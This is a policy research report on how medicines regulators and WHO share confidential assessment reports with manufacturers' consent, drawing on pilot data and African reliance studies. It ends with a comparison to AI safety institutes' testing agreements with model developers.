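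These arrangements are bilateral. According to EMA's *International agreements*, they mainly cover medicines authorized or under review through the EU's central procedure. For example, Swissmedic's *EU and Swiss regulators sign confidentiality arrangement* (2015) announced that the two sides would share non-public information on the safety, quality and efficacy of medicines already authorized or under review.

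The EU also concluded an arrangement with WHO in 2015 that left more room for companies to object. BioPharma-Reporter's *EC, EU and WHO share 'need to know' private drug data* (2015) quoted from the letter that set out its terms. Confidential information could go to people with a need to know, including national experts on secondment, members of scientific committees and consultants. However, the arrangement did not override legal duties of commercial, industrial or professional secrecy, and some exchanges could require prior authorization from the third parties concerned, which could include a manufacturer. This may be why companies still sign a consent letter such as Appendix 3A under WHO's procedure, despite the arrangement.

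In practice, the two systems differ mainly in how they treat a routine review. EMA can send an unredacted report to any regulator with which it has a confidentiality arrangement. FDA would need the manufacturer's authorization to send an equally complete report, even to a regulator whose ability to protect secrets it has certified, because the 2012 exceptions cover only inspections and dangerous drugs. Under either system, a regulator without a confidentiality arrangement must obtain the report through the company or through a procedure like WHO's.

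### The CRP-Lite pilot

FDA and WHO tested the consent route with HIV medicines. FDA reviews these for PEPFAR, the US programme that buys antiretroviral drugs for countries heavily affected by HIV. FDA applies its usual standards but often gives only "tentative approval", which means intellectual property protections prevent the company from selling the drug in the United States. PEPFAR can still buy it for use abroad. WHO then assessed many of these drugs again for its prequalification programme.

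On 30 November 2018, FDA (2018) announced a pilot, the Collaborative Registration Procedure-Lite (CRP-Lite). With the applicants' permission, FDA would give WHO "minimally-redacted" reviews of one or two HIV applications. WHO would use them to speed up its own assessment and then write reports that it could share with regulators in poorer countries, so FDA's reviews would go no further than WHO. The pilot was very small compared with the 211 antiretroviral applications that FDA had approved or tentatively approved for PEPFAR since 2004.

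In June 2019, FDA sent WHO its reviews of two applications "after appropriate consents", according to FDA's acting commissioner (Sharpless, in *FDA's Comprehensive Response to HIV*). The packages included reviews of drug master files, which can describe how an active ingredient is made. FDA had never previously shared such reviews outside the agency. It may have needed permission from the ingredient maker as well as the applicant, as is the case for the closed part of a supplier's file under WHO's procedure.

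FDA and WHO do not explain in their announcements what "minimally redacted" means. Sharpless uses that phrase for the plan but describes the reviews WHO received as "unredacted", and WHO later called them minimally redacted. The inclusion of the drug master file reviews suggests that FDA did not remove all manufacturing secrets. Personal information is the most likely omission, since even unredacted reports usually lack it, but FDA may also have cut passages whose owners had not consented to sharing them.

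The Indian manufacturer Cipla made both products: ritonavir 25 mg tablets, and tablets that combine abacavir 600 mg with lamivudine 300 mg. WHO prequalified both, but neither quickly.

| | Ritonavir | Abacavir/lamivudine |
|---|---|---|
| WHO's first review of data | July 2019 | September 2019 |
| Months in which WHO asked for more quality data | 8 | 8 |
| Longest wait for a reply from Cipla | December 2019 to January 2021 | March 2020 to August 2022 |
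| Prequalification | 30 November 2021 | 10 March 2023 |
| Time from first data review | About 28 months | About 42 months |

These dates come from WHO's *Steps before prequalification* records for ritonavir (2022) and the combination tablet (2023). WHO does not explain the long waits. Without them, the assessments would have taken about 15 and 13 months, so the totals are weak evidence of how useful FDA's reviews were. But WHO had those reviews before it first examined the data and still asked repeated questions about quality. WHO does not mention FDA's reviews in either record, so it is unclear which questions they answered or which parts of the assessment WHO skipped.

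WHO nevertheless credited the pilot with facilitating both prequalifications. In a notice dated 19 June 2024 (reprinted in Saudi Medical Journal, 2024), WHO announced that the two agencies would extend CRP-Lite to three more HIV products, which it did not name. They might expand it to other kinds of medicine if the results were encouraging. Neither agency appears to have published an outcome since.

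CRP-Lite showed that companies will sometimes let FDA share even its most sensitive reviews with WHO. It provides much weaker evidence that this saves time, because it covered only two products and WHO published no comparison with similar applications it assessed without FDA's help.

### The National Academies' proposal

FDA had also asked the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and medicine, to examine how regulators could make more use of each other's work. The National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020) concluded that no regulator has the resources to meet all its responsibilities alone. It recommended that governments allow regulators to share their reports in "essentially unredacted form", with only personal information removed.

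The committee's legal request was narrower than its general recommendation. It asked policymakers, and Congress in particular, to "weigh the challenges and opportunities" of letting regulators share complete inspection reports with other regulators. It gave factory inspections as its example and proposed no statutory wording. US law already allowed FDA to share trade secrets from inspections with certified governments, so in practice the change would have helped regulators without that certification. Many of them are in poorer countries, which the committee especially wanted to help.

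The committee also asked companies to encourage regulators to share less redacted or, preferably, unredacted reports with partners they trust. A company can do this by consenting, without waiting for the law to change.

The argument for full reports rested partly on mutual recognition agreements, under which regulators accept each other's work as equivalent to their own. The committee counted 14 such agreements for medicines, most limited to manufacturing inspections and batch release. It judged that these agreements can work only if the shared reports are complete and essentially free of redactions. It drew on meetings with regulators, companies and patient groups, written comments from selected regulators, and a literature search. This is good evidence of what practitioners consider an obstacle, but the committee did not measure how much faster regulators decide when they receive unredacted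 reports.

Congress does not seem to have acted on the request. The edition of the U.S. Code that the Government Publishing Office certified in September 2025 lists no amendment to section 708 after 2012. FDA's regulation was also unchanged as of 2 January 2025, the currency date given by FindLaw, a legal publisher. The company's consent is therefore still needed to share a routine US review that contains manufacturing secrets.

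### Do regulators accept too many claims of secrecy?

Critics of the pharmaceutical industry argue that companies label too much of their data confidential and that regulators let them. Most of this dispute concerns publication. Prescrire, an independent French drug bulletin, welcomed EMA's decision to start publishing large quantities of clinical data in 2016, but objected that companies could first black out large parts of the documents, including data from clinical study reports. It called for an official enquiry into EMA's failings.

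Health Action International's *EU Clinical Trials Regulation* accused EMA of reading the exceptions to transparency too broadly. EMA had proposed letting companies defer publication of some information, such as trial protocols, for up to 10 years after a trial ended. Pierre Chirac of the Medicines in Europe Forum, a drug policy campaign group, predicted that trial sponsors would feel entitled to delay publication or avoid it. In his view, EMA was treating clinical trials as industry data when they were scientific data of public interest.

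Prescrire's complaint is evidence that companies have removed material from published documents, but it does not show that they remove the same material from reports that regulators exchange in confidence. It is still relevant to WHO's procedure, because a company used to making broad claims of secrecy in public documents may well make similar claims when it masks passages under the 2018 guideline.

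Defenders of confidentiality answer that regulators hold these documents only because companies supplied them. Mondaq's *Transparency of pre-clinical and clinical trial data in the EU* points out that this makes them different from an institution's own policy papers, and that a broad right of access may overlook the commercial information they contain. It also acknowledges a perception that companies have hidden unhelpful results. A stronger version of the defence is that firms would disclose less to regulators if they expected the information to become public. This is plausible, but it seems to rest on reasoning rather than recorded cases.

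A medicines company that leaves out required trial data risks being refused approval and losing the market, so it would be more likely to hold back optional information or decline to sign a consent letter. The argument is stronger for AI, where developers have often given institutes early access to their models by agreement and could withdraw it.

Regulators have reason to fear that leaks would reduce sharing. In their 2017 commitment, the FDA and its European counterparts each acknowledged that public disclosure could "seriously jeopardize" their future dealings. No commitment obliges a regulator to share, so it can stop sending reports to a partner that leaks one.

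The industry's more recent statements favour exchange between regulators, provided that the recipients can protect confidential information. *The role of assessment reports in enabling regulatory reliance* (2025), published by IFPMA, the international federation of pharmaceutical manufacturers, describes sharing assessment reports as a key enabler of reliance. A companion paper, *Best practices for unilateral reliance for initial marketing authorization and post-approval changes* (2025), adds that effective reliance depends on strong internal systems for managing confidential information, including non-public assessment reports.

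## How often manufacturers have agreed: the registration records

The industry federation's support for exchanging reports does not commit any individual company. WHO's usage figures are better evidence, because a company cannot use the procedure without agreeing to disclosure. WHO does not publish the number of signed consent letters, but it counts applications. Each application means that a company has let one more regulator read the confidential reports on a product.

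WHO counts each route separately. The most relevant figures here are for medicines and vaccines that a reference authority has approved, because on that route both the company and the authority must agree to share the assessment reports.

### Registrations since 2020

WHO has presented two versions of the running total for this route, one in slides for a webinar series run by IFPMA (2024) and the other in slides by Roldão Santos. The Roldão Santos slides also give the median time from application to registration.

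| Year | Total registrations (2024 slides) | Total registrations (2025 slides) | Median working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 75 | 36 | not given |
| 2021 | 98 | 95 | 110 |
| 2022 | 126 | 123 | 76 |
| 2023 | 165 | 162 | 131 |
| 2024 | 201 (to August) | 218 | 121 |
| 2025 | – | 243 (to October) | 111 |

The two versions differ substantially only for 2020. The lower figure is more credible because WHO and EMA data show a total of just 59 in mid-2021. The median times include the company's time as well as the regulator's, so they can exceed the 90 working days that regulators promise even when every regulator meets its deadline.

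The most recent figures come from WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026), the annual report for 2025. WHO counted 41 registrations on this route in all of 2025, which would bring the total to about 259. The increase in 2024 was 56. The report also lists 69 participants in December 2025 (68 national authorities and the Caribbean Community). Roldão Santos had counted 68 agreements a month earlier.

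Roldão Santos gives 368 as the number of product submissions in 2025, but this is almost certainly the total since the procedure began. WHO had already counted 299 submissions by August 2024. The proportion that led to registration also fits a running total:

- mid-2021: 59 of 88 submissions, or 67 percent
- August 2024: 201 of 299, or 67 percent
- October 2025: 243 of 368, or 66 percent

If 368 is the total, companies made 69 submissions in the 14 months to October 2025, or about five a month, compared with between five and six a month over the previous three years. Meanwhile, the number of agreements WHO had with regulators for this route rose from 25 in 2020 to 63 in September 2024 and 68 in November 2025. A shortage of willing recipients therefore does not seem to limit use of the procedure.

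WHO itself listed "relatively low uptake" among the procedure's challenges in 2024. *A Road Map for Strengthening and Diversifying Regulatory Pathways in Africa* (Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo, 2026), a paper for the think tank Center for Global Development, describes participation as more cumbersome than intended. The paper uses 2023 figures and focuses on the route for products that WHO has prequalified, so it is better evidence of how informed outsiders see the procedure than of its current use.

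That older route, which usually needs only the company's permission, is used much more. WHO counted 198 registrations across all its collaborative procedures in 2025, of which 115 were for prequalified medicines and vaccines. Another 38 were for diagnostic tests and four were for vector control products, although the figure for diagnostic tests in slides from WHO (2026) is 41. The total for all routes since the start was 1,712.

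A few companies may account for much of this use. Macleods (2024), which makes generic medicines for tuberculosis, HIV and malaria, reported 403 registrations through the prequalification route, with about 117 more on the way. WHO had counted 1,050 registrations of medicines and vaccines on that route by August 2024, so Macleods may account for roughly a third of them.

### The reference authorities that take part

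The procedure began with two reference authorities, EMA and the UK regulator. It had seven by September 2024 and eight by November 2025, when the list also included Germany's Paul-Ehrlich-Institut. By mid-2021, EMA assessments had supported 47 of the 59 approvals, covering 14 medicines, and UK assessments had supported the other 12, covering two.

The US, Canadian and Japanese regulators are not on the list, and WHO does not explain why in its descriptions of the procedure. The rules do not exclude them. According to Roldão Santos, "any SRA that can share reports can participate". An authority that does not accept WHO's conditions can stay out without giving a reason.

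Lack of status and US law can both be ruled out as explanations. WHO's 2018 definition of a reference authority covers all three regulators. WHO also recognized Canada and Japan as WHO-Listed Authorities in 2025 and concluded its evaluation of the United States. US law does not prevent FDA from joining, since FDA can share its reviews if the data owners consent, as it did in the CRP-Lite pilot.

The draft procedure, which WHO has put out for consultation, would increase the number of potential reference authorities. It would cover medicines approved by WHO-Listed Authorities, and there were 41 of these in 38 countries at the end of 2025.

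### Lenacapavir

WHO's best-known recent case is lenacapavir, Gilead's tablets and injection for preventing HIV infection. EMA, WHO and Gilead began planning its submission to African regulators in the second quarter of 2024, well before any of those regulators had an application to review.

EMA assessed the medicine in the first three quarters of 2025 under EU-Medicines for all (EU-M4all), a procedure for medicines intended for use outside the European Union. WHO and regulators from the countries expected to use a medicine can nominate experts to take part in these assessments. EMA's timetable allows 210 days, or 150 if it accelerates the review. After EMA gave a positive opinion, Gilead applied in the last quarter of the year through the collaborative procedure, in which WHO passes on the full reports, and named 11 target countries.

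Zambia approved both forms of lenacapavir on 4 November 2025, after 12 working days. Zimbabwe followed on 19 November, after 18 working days. Botswana, Malawi, Rwanda and Tanzania also approved the medicine on an accelerated timetable before the end of the year, according to WHO's annual report, which does not give the number of days. WHO does not include the other five target countries (Kenya, Uganda, Namibia, Nigeria and Ethiopia) among those that approved it in 2025.

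Gilead applied in South Africa in March 2025 through the ordinary national route, while EMA was still assessing the medicine. The South African regulator approved it at the end of October, after a review of about seven months. It still finished a few days before Zambia, because Zambia had waited for the European opinion. Zambia's 12-day review therefore mainly saved its reviewers work. How much earlier the medicine became available depends on how long Zambia's ordinary review would have taken, which WHO does not estimate.

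The lenacapavir case is also unusual because Gilead, EMA and WHO had more than a year to prepare, and reviewers in the target countries may already have known the data from the European assessment. The median registration in 2025 took 111 working days, or about five months. Even so, the case is good evidence that a large company will let many regulators read full reports on a new and commercially important product if it wants rapid approval in their countries.

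### What participants said about the pilot

WHO evaluated the procedure's pilot phase, which ran from 2015 to 2018, by reviewing documents, interviewing participants and using web questionnaires. Regulators in the receiving countries made up 60 percent of the people interviewed and 62 percent of those surveyed, while companies made up only 13 percent of the people interviewed and 25 percent of those surveyed. The rest came from reference authorities and, for the interviews, also from WHO.

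Receiving regulators estimated that the procedure cut their review time by about 40 percent on average, compared with their own fastest national route. Roldão Santos states that most regulators reported saving 180 days. Both figures are self-reported. Nobody randomly assigned applications to the two routes, and a company may well choose the collaborative route for products it expects to be easy to approve.

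Companies said faster registration was one of their main reasons for continuing to take part. They also had lower costs, because they could send the same application to several countries and faced fewer factory inspections and repeat laboratory tests. Some also said that taking part was an ethical and civic responsibility.

They complained mostly that receiving regulators did not deliver the promised benefit. Too few countries took part, and those that did varied in how far they relied on the reports. Some missed their deadlines, and others still demanded their own inspections, tests or extra technical information. Companies also found some regulators hard to reach and wanted clearer guidance on handling later changes to a product.

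The companies did not list leaks or loss of trade secrets among their main difficulties, which is a mildly encouraging sign that the confidentiality terms have worked. However, the sample included only companies that had already accepted those terms, so it left out any that stayed away because they feared a leak. The evaluation covers why companies used the procedure and what annoyed them about it, but not why others avoided it.

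Regulators complained that they received too few applications. They attributed most delays to companies that submitted incomplete files or files that differed from those the reference authority had assessed. All the participants said they were willing to continue.

Many of the early approvals came from a few countries. By mid-2021, regulators in 23 countries had approved at least one of the 16 medicines companies had submitted. Namibia had approved nine of them, Zimbabwe seven and Tanzania five.

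### Products with no full report to share

A manufacturer's consent is of little use if the organization that receives it does not have the report. This happened with medicines that WHO had prequalified based on another authority's approval, an abridged pathway that WHO (2025) calls "full reliance". WHO's March notice, *PQT/MED* (2025), confirms that the lack of full reports kept these products out of the collaborative procedure for prequalified medicines.

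Many of these products could still use the reference-authority route, which covers anything that a participating reference authority has approved. But if WHO had prequalified a medicine on the basis of FDA's approval, and no participating authority had assessed it, neither route was open. A reviewer in Malawi would then have had to start from the company's own data, even though one of the world's best-resourced regulators had approved the medicine.

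WHO's March 2025 pilot is meant to close this gap. It covers products approved since the start of 2012, because WHO considers files from then on similar enough to its own. WHO introduced its guidelines on showing that a generic matches the original medicine in that year. Companies whose products are already on WHO's list can apply to have them reclassified. WHO's *Procedure to enable prequalification of products approved by SRAs for use outside* (2025), a companion pilot, extends the option to medicines with only a positive opinion or a tentative approval.

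WHO limited the first pilot to products approved by nine authorities that have long supported abridged prequalification. FDA is one of them, but its inclusion does not mean that it has agreed to release its reports. The authority must still give written permission for each product. An organization that expects others to use its conclusions would do better to get permission to receive and forward the reports at the start than to seek it years later.

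### Refusals that nobody counts

WHO's figures cover only companies that have already agreed to use the procedure. Before applying, a company has to settle with WHO which product to include, which reference authority to ask and which countries to approach. The figures omit cases where a company decides against the procedure or leaves a country off its consent letter, and cases where a reference authority declines a request. WHO also does not publish the number of medicines that would have been eligible, so nobody can calculate what share of companies consent.

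The company had consented in each of the 125 submissions that had not led to registration by October 2025, so this figure cannot replace the missing number. Regulators may still have been reviewing some of these submissions and may have rejected others, and companies may have withdrawn some, but WHO does not give a breakdown.

The totals also overstate how many separate decisions companies have made. The 88 submissions by mid-2021 involved 16 medicines, an average of between five and six countries each. If the same ratio held in 2025, the 368 submissions would represent fewer than 70 medicines, from even fewer companies.

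Products for HIV, malaria, tuberculosis and reproductive health made up about 60 percent of registrations on the reference-authority route in August 2024, so the registered medicines do not represent the market as a whole. International programmes buy large quantities of these products for poorer countries, which gives their manufacturers a reason to register them quickly in many places. Companies with other products may benefit less from agreeing to share their assessment reports, and may have more confidential information to protect.

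Vaccine manufacturers have had their own reasons to hesitate. DCVMN (2022), a network of manufacturers in developing countries, complained that regulators did not tell companies whether they had accepted an application for the prequalification route. It also objected that countries still applied their own rules to later product changes, and that WHO published no list of the vaccines registered this way. The route evidently fell out of use for vaccines, since WHO reports "reactivating" it in 2025. The next approval took 23 working days, and 11 more applications were in progress at the end of the year.

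Every consent in these figures accompanied an application to sell a product in the country that received the report. An AI developer would usually have to let a government read a confidential assessment without asking it for market approval, and the figures include no case of a company doing that.

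## What African reviewers say about redacted and missing reports

South Africa's regulator runs its own abridged pathway, and its staff have studied the applications that arrive without a report. WHO's figures don't include these applications.

When the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA) replaced an older council in February 2018, it inherited about 16,000 applications to register medicines or change existing registrations (Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance*). The council had reviewed every application in full, and between 2011 and 2017 it took a median of 2,092 days, or nearly six years, to register a new product. SAHPRA set up a separate project for the backlog, asked companies to resubmit their applications and, from 2019, let its reviewers rely on foreign assessments. It cleared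 the backlog by December 2022.

### How the South African pathway works

A company that wants an abridged review must still send SAHPRA the complete application dossier. Keyter, Salek and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation of a Framework for an Abridged Review Using Good Reliance Practices*, list what else SAHPRA has requested since 2019:

- the unredacted assessment report of a reference authority, with EMA as the default choice
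- the company's correspondence with that authority about safety, efficacy or the authority's queries
- the plan for managing the medicine's risks, and the latest periodic safety report
- the product information that the reference authority approved
- a summary of the main regulatory facts on SAHPRA's own form

The applicant has to obtain the report. A company with a European approval may already have it on file. Otherwise the company asks the reference authority to release it, or gives SAHPRA a "letter of access", which allows SAHPRA to request the report directly. Under WHO's procedure, WHO collects the report and the reference authority has 30 days to supply it, while a letter of access comes with no comparable deadline.

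Keyter, Salek and colleagues (2021) explain in *South African Regulatory Authority* that SAHPRA's reviewer first uses the report to check that the product is the same, and that the dosage form, strength, ingredients, indications, warnings and even the product name must match. A template directs the reviewer to the critical parts of the quality data. For the clinical part, the reviewer reads the company's overviews of the animal and human studies but may open the full study reports if something looks wrong. The reviewer also considers whether disease patterns, ethnic factors or medical practice in South Africa could change the balance of benefits and risks.

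SAHPRA can review the quality and clinical parts of an application by different routes. If a company has a good European report on its trials but none on manufacturing, SAHPRA can abridge the clinical review and assess the quality data in full. It also has a shorter "verification" review for medicines that at least two reference authorities have registered.

If the unredacted report is unavailable, SAHPRA looks for the public version. Its rules allow reviewers to rely on a redacted report that contains enough scientific data, for example on the active ingredient. If the report contains too little data, the application goes to full review.

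### Consent without delivery

Only 20 to 30 percent of the applications in the backlog project came with an unredacted report and qualified for abridged review. Companies also gave SAHPRA more than 130 letters of access, which covered EMA, FDA, WHO and the British and Canadian regulators, among others. Danks and colleagues report that SAHPRA obtained fewer than five unredacted reports by contacting these bodies directly.

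The applicants behind those letters had agreed to disclosure, so most of the failures must have had another cause. Danks and colleagues do not say how many reference authorities refused, answered too late or never replied. Moeti, Litedu and Joubert (2023), in *Regulatory registration timelines of generic medicines in South Africa*, write that reference authorities took months to supply reports because of competing priorities. Some authorities also wanted a declaration from the company that held the original approval, which might not be the company applying in South Africa. Getting this declaration could also take months.

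SAHPRA responded by signing memoranda of understanding with FDA, EMA and the British, Australian and Swiss regulators, among others. This was sensible, since a reference authority has little reason to hurry for a regulator it has no arrangement with. An AI institute could be just as slow to act on a developer's consent if none of its staff had the job of preparing and sending the findings.

Most of the reports that did arrive came from Europe. Danks and colleagues studied the quality review of 72 applications for new medicines, of which 43 included an unredacted quality report. Of those 43, 31 had a report from EMA, 10 had one from the Australian regulator, and none had one from FDA. In the clinical comparison, 50 of 77 applications had an unredacted clinical report, and only one of those 50 included a report from FDA. This fits the strict US rules on manufacturing secrets. *Strengthening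 the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* similarly concludes that EMA is the main reliance partner for regulators in general, because unredacted FDA reports are hard to obtain and few Japanese reports are available in translation.

Companies see the problem too. In *Reliance into Action*, Colmagne Poulard, Ausborn and colleagues (2025) surveyed 42 companies in March and April 2023 about their use of European assessments abroad. Twenty-two named the unredacted report as a hurdle, second only to extra local paperwork, which 27 named. Fourteen pointed to the lack of a confidentiality agreement between the two regulators. The survey did not distinguish companies that could not get the report from those that preferred not to share it, so it is weak evidence on willingness to consent.

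### Why reliance did not clear the generics backlog

SAHPRA had expected to use abridged or verification reviews for most generic medicines, but only about 20 percent of applications were eligible. The rest needed full review.

Missing reports were the main obstacle. Moeti and colleagues describe well-known generics, made to published quality standards, that SAHPRA put through a comprehensive review because no unredacted report was available. They consider this a waste of scarce staff because the products posed negligible risk.

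Even with a report, a reviewer could end up doing more work than a full review alone would take. Many products had changed repeatedly since the reference authority first approved them, and the company often had no letters showing that the authority had accepted the changes. In those cases, SAHPRA reviewed the application in full and also had to validate the information from the reference authority. Many of SAHPRA's assessors considered the changes a major concern, but one told Danks and colleagues that they "should not be of any concern whatsoever", because SAHPRA had the expertise to evaluate them.

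SAHPRA eventually found another way to handle generics that lacked reports. It gave reviewers batches of similar applications, held weekly meetings to discuss their findings, and focused its questions on points that affected the product's risk. In the first trial, which began in September 2021 and covered 63 applications, the unit that assesses quality took a median of 68 days to finish an application. In a second trial of 159 applications, the median was 73 days.

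Moeti and colleagues compare these results with a median of 501 days for ordinary full reviews in the backlog project. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the 68 days evidently exclude the time applications spent waiting for a reviewer (a median of 431 days in the first trial), while the 501 days appear to include it. The total time to registration fell much less, from 591 to 511 days. Still, the trials suggest that a regulator with no access to foreign reports can save a good deal of review time by focusing on risk.

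### How much redaction reviewers will accept

For a 2020 study, Keyter and colleagues sent nine regulators a questionnaire asking what kind of report they needed. Six replied: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Thailand and the Gulf Health Council. None was African, although the study's purpose was to advise South Africa.

Five of the six regulators said they required unredacted reports for an abridged review. Three said they could use redacted ones if the redactions were light and all the necessary information remained. Three also used public reports. Regulators could give several answers, and at least two of the five that "required" unredacted reports must also have said they could use lightly redacted ones, so their requirement seems to have been closer to a strong preference.

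The regulators also wanted the reference authority's questions to the company, the company's answers and any post-approval commitments it had made. Five of the six studied the reference authority's report in detail during an abridged review. The barriers they named included the lack of an unredacted report and companies avoiding the abridged route because they could not supply the documents.

The study also drew on two discussion groups of regulators, companies, academics and patient representatives. The 16 participants who met in South Africa in March 2018 agreed that public reports were often heavily redacted and poorly suited to supporting a regulator's decision.

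SAHPRA's own assessors had more practical experience by the time Danks and colleagues questioned them. The assessors completed a questionnaire, and those who reviewed quality data also joined a group discussion. On the whole, they found enough information in the reports to be confident that the product was the same. But they considered it essential that applicants supply the full cycle of unredacted reports, meaning the successive reports of the review rather than only one.

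Reviewers found some authorities' reports more useful than others because the level of redaction varied. Multinational companies were also more likely to send complete sets of documents, including the reference authority's questions and the companies' answers. One clinical assessor said the quality of the documents depended on whether the applicant was "well known, well established, and well capitalized". A small generics company may therefore lose access to the faster route because of its poor records, even if its product is as good as a larger competitor's.

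The assessors also valued the reports for training. New reviewers could see how an experienced regulator examined an application, wrote up its findings and phrased its questions. They would learn much less from a public summary that gives only the conclusions.

These opinions come from a favourable sample. Danks and colleagues acknowledge that only assessors willing to work on the backlog project took part, and they do not say how many responded. Several of the researchers worked for SAHPRA, so the regulator was partly judging its own programme. The assessors' views on missing information are still credible, because they had used these reports to make decisions and had little to gain from inventing a problem.

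### Is the final report enough?

Colmagne Poulard and colleagues, the EMA staff and industry representatives behind the 2025 company survey, disagree with the South African assessors about the full cycle of reports. They argue that the public report, the approval letter and the certificate of good manufacturing practice provide a good basis for reliance. If a regulator does not accept the public report, they recommend the final assessment report. They consider the interim reports, which EMA's reviewers write at set points during the procedure, useful for training but duplicative in routine work.

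Suppose EMA's reviewers asked a company to set a stricter limit on an impurity, and the company agreed. The final report should give the new limit, which a South African reviewer could use to check that the product is the same. The interim report would also explain why EMA was worried and what the company first proposed. Those details could save the South African reviewer from asking the same question, but they matter less for that check. The European argument is therefore fairly convincing if the final report is unredacted.

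However, the company may redact the report before sending it. EMA advises applicants to share the final report themselves and makes them liable for any disclosure. They must redact personal data, as well as commercial information on quality and manufacturing where appropriate or legally necessary. A cautious company could easily remove details that a reviewer needs to compare the two products. WHO's consent letter is meant to prevent this.

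Some South African assessors found public reports useful as a supplement, and clinical reviewers consulted those published by EMA and FDA. But Danks and colleagues found that public reports often lacked details about how the reference authority had reached its decision. The EMA and industry group has an interest in less disclosure and paperwork, while reviewers have an interest in asking for everything. None of these studies compared the decisions reviewers made with the public and the unredacted report on the same medicine, which would be the most direct test of whether public reports are enough.

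### How much time the reports saved

Danks and colleagues compared abridged and full reviews within the backlog project. The table gives median times in calendar days, including the time companies took to answer questions. For generics, the same unit reviews the quality data and the bioequivalence studies, which test whether the body absorbs the copy the same way as the original.

| Stage | Abridged review | Full review |
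|---|---|---|
| New medicine, quality data | 125 | 284 |
| New medicine, clinical data | 230 | 329 |
| New medicine, whole authorization | 446 | 619 |
| Generic, quality and bioequivalence data | 122 | 272 |

The reports are probably not the only reason for the difference. SAHPRA did not assign applications to the two routes at random, and companies that could supply full reports may have submitted better applications. These companies took a median of 34 days to answer SAHPRA's questions about the quality of new medicines, compared with 105 days for companies in full reviews. The researchers suspect that full reviews led to more demanding questions. A full review also covers the confidential part of the ingredient supplier's file, so the supplier has to answer some of the questions.

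Earlier results were much weaker. Among backlog medicines that SAHPRA approved in 2020, abridged reviews of new medicines took a median of 303 days and full reviews 336, according to the 2021 study by Keyter and colleagues. For generics, abridged reviews took slightly longer than full reviews, at 261 days against 251. The researchers thought reviewers were probably still examining parts of the dossier that the reference authority had already assessed. SAHPRA later changed its abridged process during the backlog project, and Danks and colleagues drew half of the generic molecules in their sample from before that change and half from during or after it.

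The clinical reviewers remained cautious even when they had an unredacted report. Danks and colleagues compared the product information that SAHPRA approved for 50 new medicines with the reference authority's version. The contraindications, which are the situations in which a medicine should not be used, differed for 37 of them. The advice on fertility, pregnancy and breastfeeding differed for 42. In one case, SAHPRA's version included 13 contraindications that were missing from EMA's.

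The researchers suggest several explanations. The clinical committee that endorses these decisions was reluctant to rely on other regulators, some assessors may not have trusted the reference authority, and South African patients may respond differently. They also propose that EMA explain the reasoning behind its product information more fully. A more detailed report might have helped assessors who did not understand why EMA had left out a warning, but it would have made little difference to those who distrusted reliance in general.

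### Other African regulators

Other African regulators have used reliance far less than South Africa. Semete-Makokotlela, Mahlangu and colleagues (2021), in *Needs-driven talent and competency development for the next generation of regulatory scientists*, counted how three of them handled applications in 2020:

| Regulator | Applications | Handled by reliance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 958 | 25 | 2.6% |
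| South Africa, current applications | 359 | 149 | 41.5% |
| South Africa, backlog project | 178 | 86 | 48.3% |
| Zimbabwe | 191 | 22 | 11.5% |

The researchers counted both abridged and verification reviews as reliance and did not record how many used an unredacted report. The South African figure for current applications is also doubtful. Keyter and colleagues reported in their 2021 study that SAHPRA reviewed all current applications in full that year and used reliance only for the backlog. Two SAHPRA officials co-wrote both papers, but neither paper explains the contradiction. The figures for Ghana and Zimbabwe are therefore more reliable evidence that African regulators were using reliance unevenly.

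More recently, *Regulatory Performance of African National Medicines Regulatory Authorities* (Owusu-Asante, Darko and colleagues, 2025) compared six regulators that WHO has graded at level 3: Egypt, Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. Most of the data came from questionnaires that the regulators completed about themselves, but the data for Egypt came from public information. The regulators listed slow delivery of reports by reference authorities among the barriers to efficient review. The study does not give the number of regulators affected or the length of the delays, but it suggests that the delays SAHPRA experienced during the backlog project have continued despite the memoranda it signed.

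By 2023 Ghana was using abridged review for all 16 new active substances it approved, in an average of 116 days. In South Africa, abridged reviews of new active substances averaged 102 working days and full reviews 243. For generics, abridged reviews averaged 232 working days and full reviews 240. South Africa's figures for both 2020 and 2023 suggest that abridged review does little to speed up a generic's overall approval, even though Danks and colleagues found large savings at the quality stage. An application can still wait for an inspection or for another unit to finish its work.

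The comparison is less reliable for Nigeria. Owusu-Asante and colleagues praise its 30-day average for abridged reviews of new active substances, but that average seems to come from a single product. They state elsewhere that Nigeria does not use abridged review.

Egypt offers companies an incentive to supply the unredacted report. It has two reliance routes for biological medicines, such as vaccines, that EMA or FDA has approved. On the first, the company provides the complete unredacted report and all the questions and answers it exchanged with the reference authority. Egypt can then grant a conditional authorization before its laboratory tests samples, and run the tests when the first shipment arrives. On the second, the company need not provide the report, but Egypt must finish the laboratory tests before it authorizes the medicine.

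## What AI agreements and laws allow institutes to pass on

Egypt can reward companies for supplying an unredacted report because they need its approval to sell their medicines there. Most AI institutes lack this leverage and test models by agreement with developers, so what they may pass on depends first on what each developer has accepted, and then on agreements between governments and on national law. No institute appears to have published an equivalent of WHO's consent letter.

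### The US institute's agreements with developers

The US institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their release and study with the companies how to evaluate and reduce risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies "in close collaboration" with the UK institute.

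British testers could hardly contribute to that feedback without learning something about the American results, or at least comparing them with their own. The companies presumably knew this when they signed. But NIST published only a press release, so it is unclear whether the companies gave written permission, whether it covered full transcripts or only conclusions, and what the UK institute could do with the material afterwards.

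In May 2026 the institute, by then renamed CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the earlier agreements had been renegotiated to reflect instructions from the Secretary of Commerce and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

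NIST's second announcement is mostly about sharing within the US government. Evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they give feedback through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. One stated purpose is to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of international competition. The second announcement, unlike the first, does not mention the UK institute or any other foreign partner.

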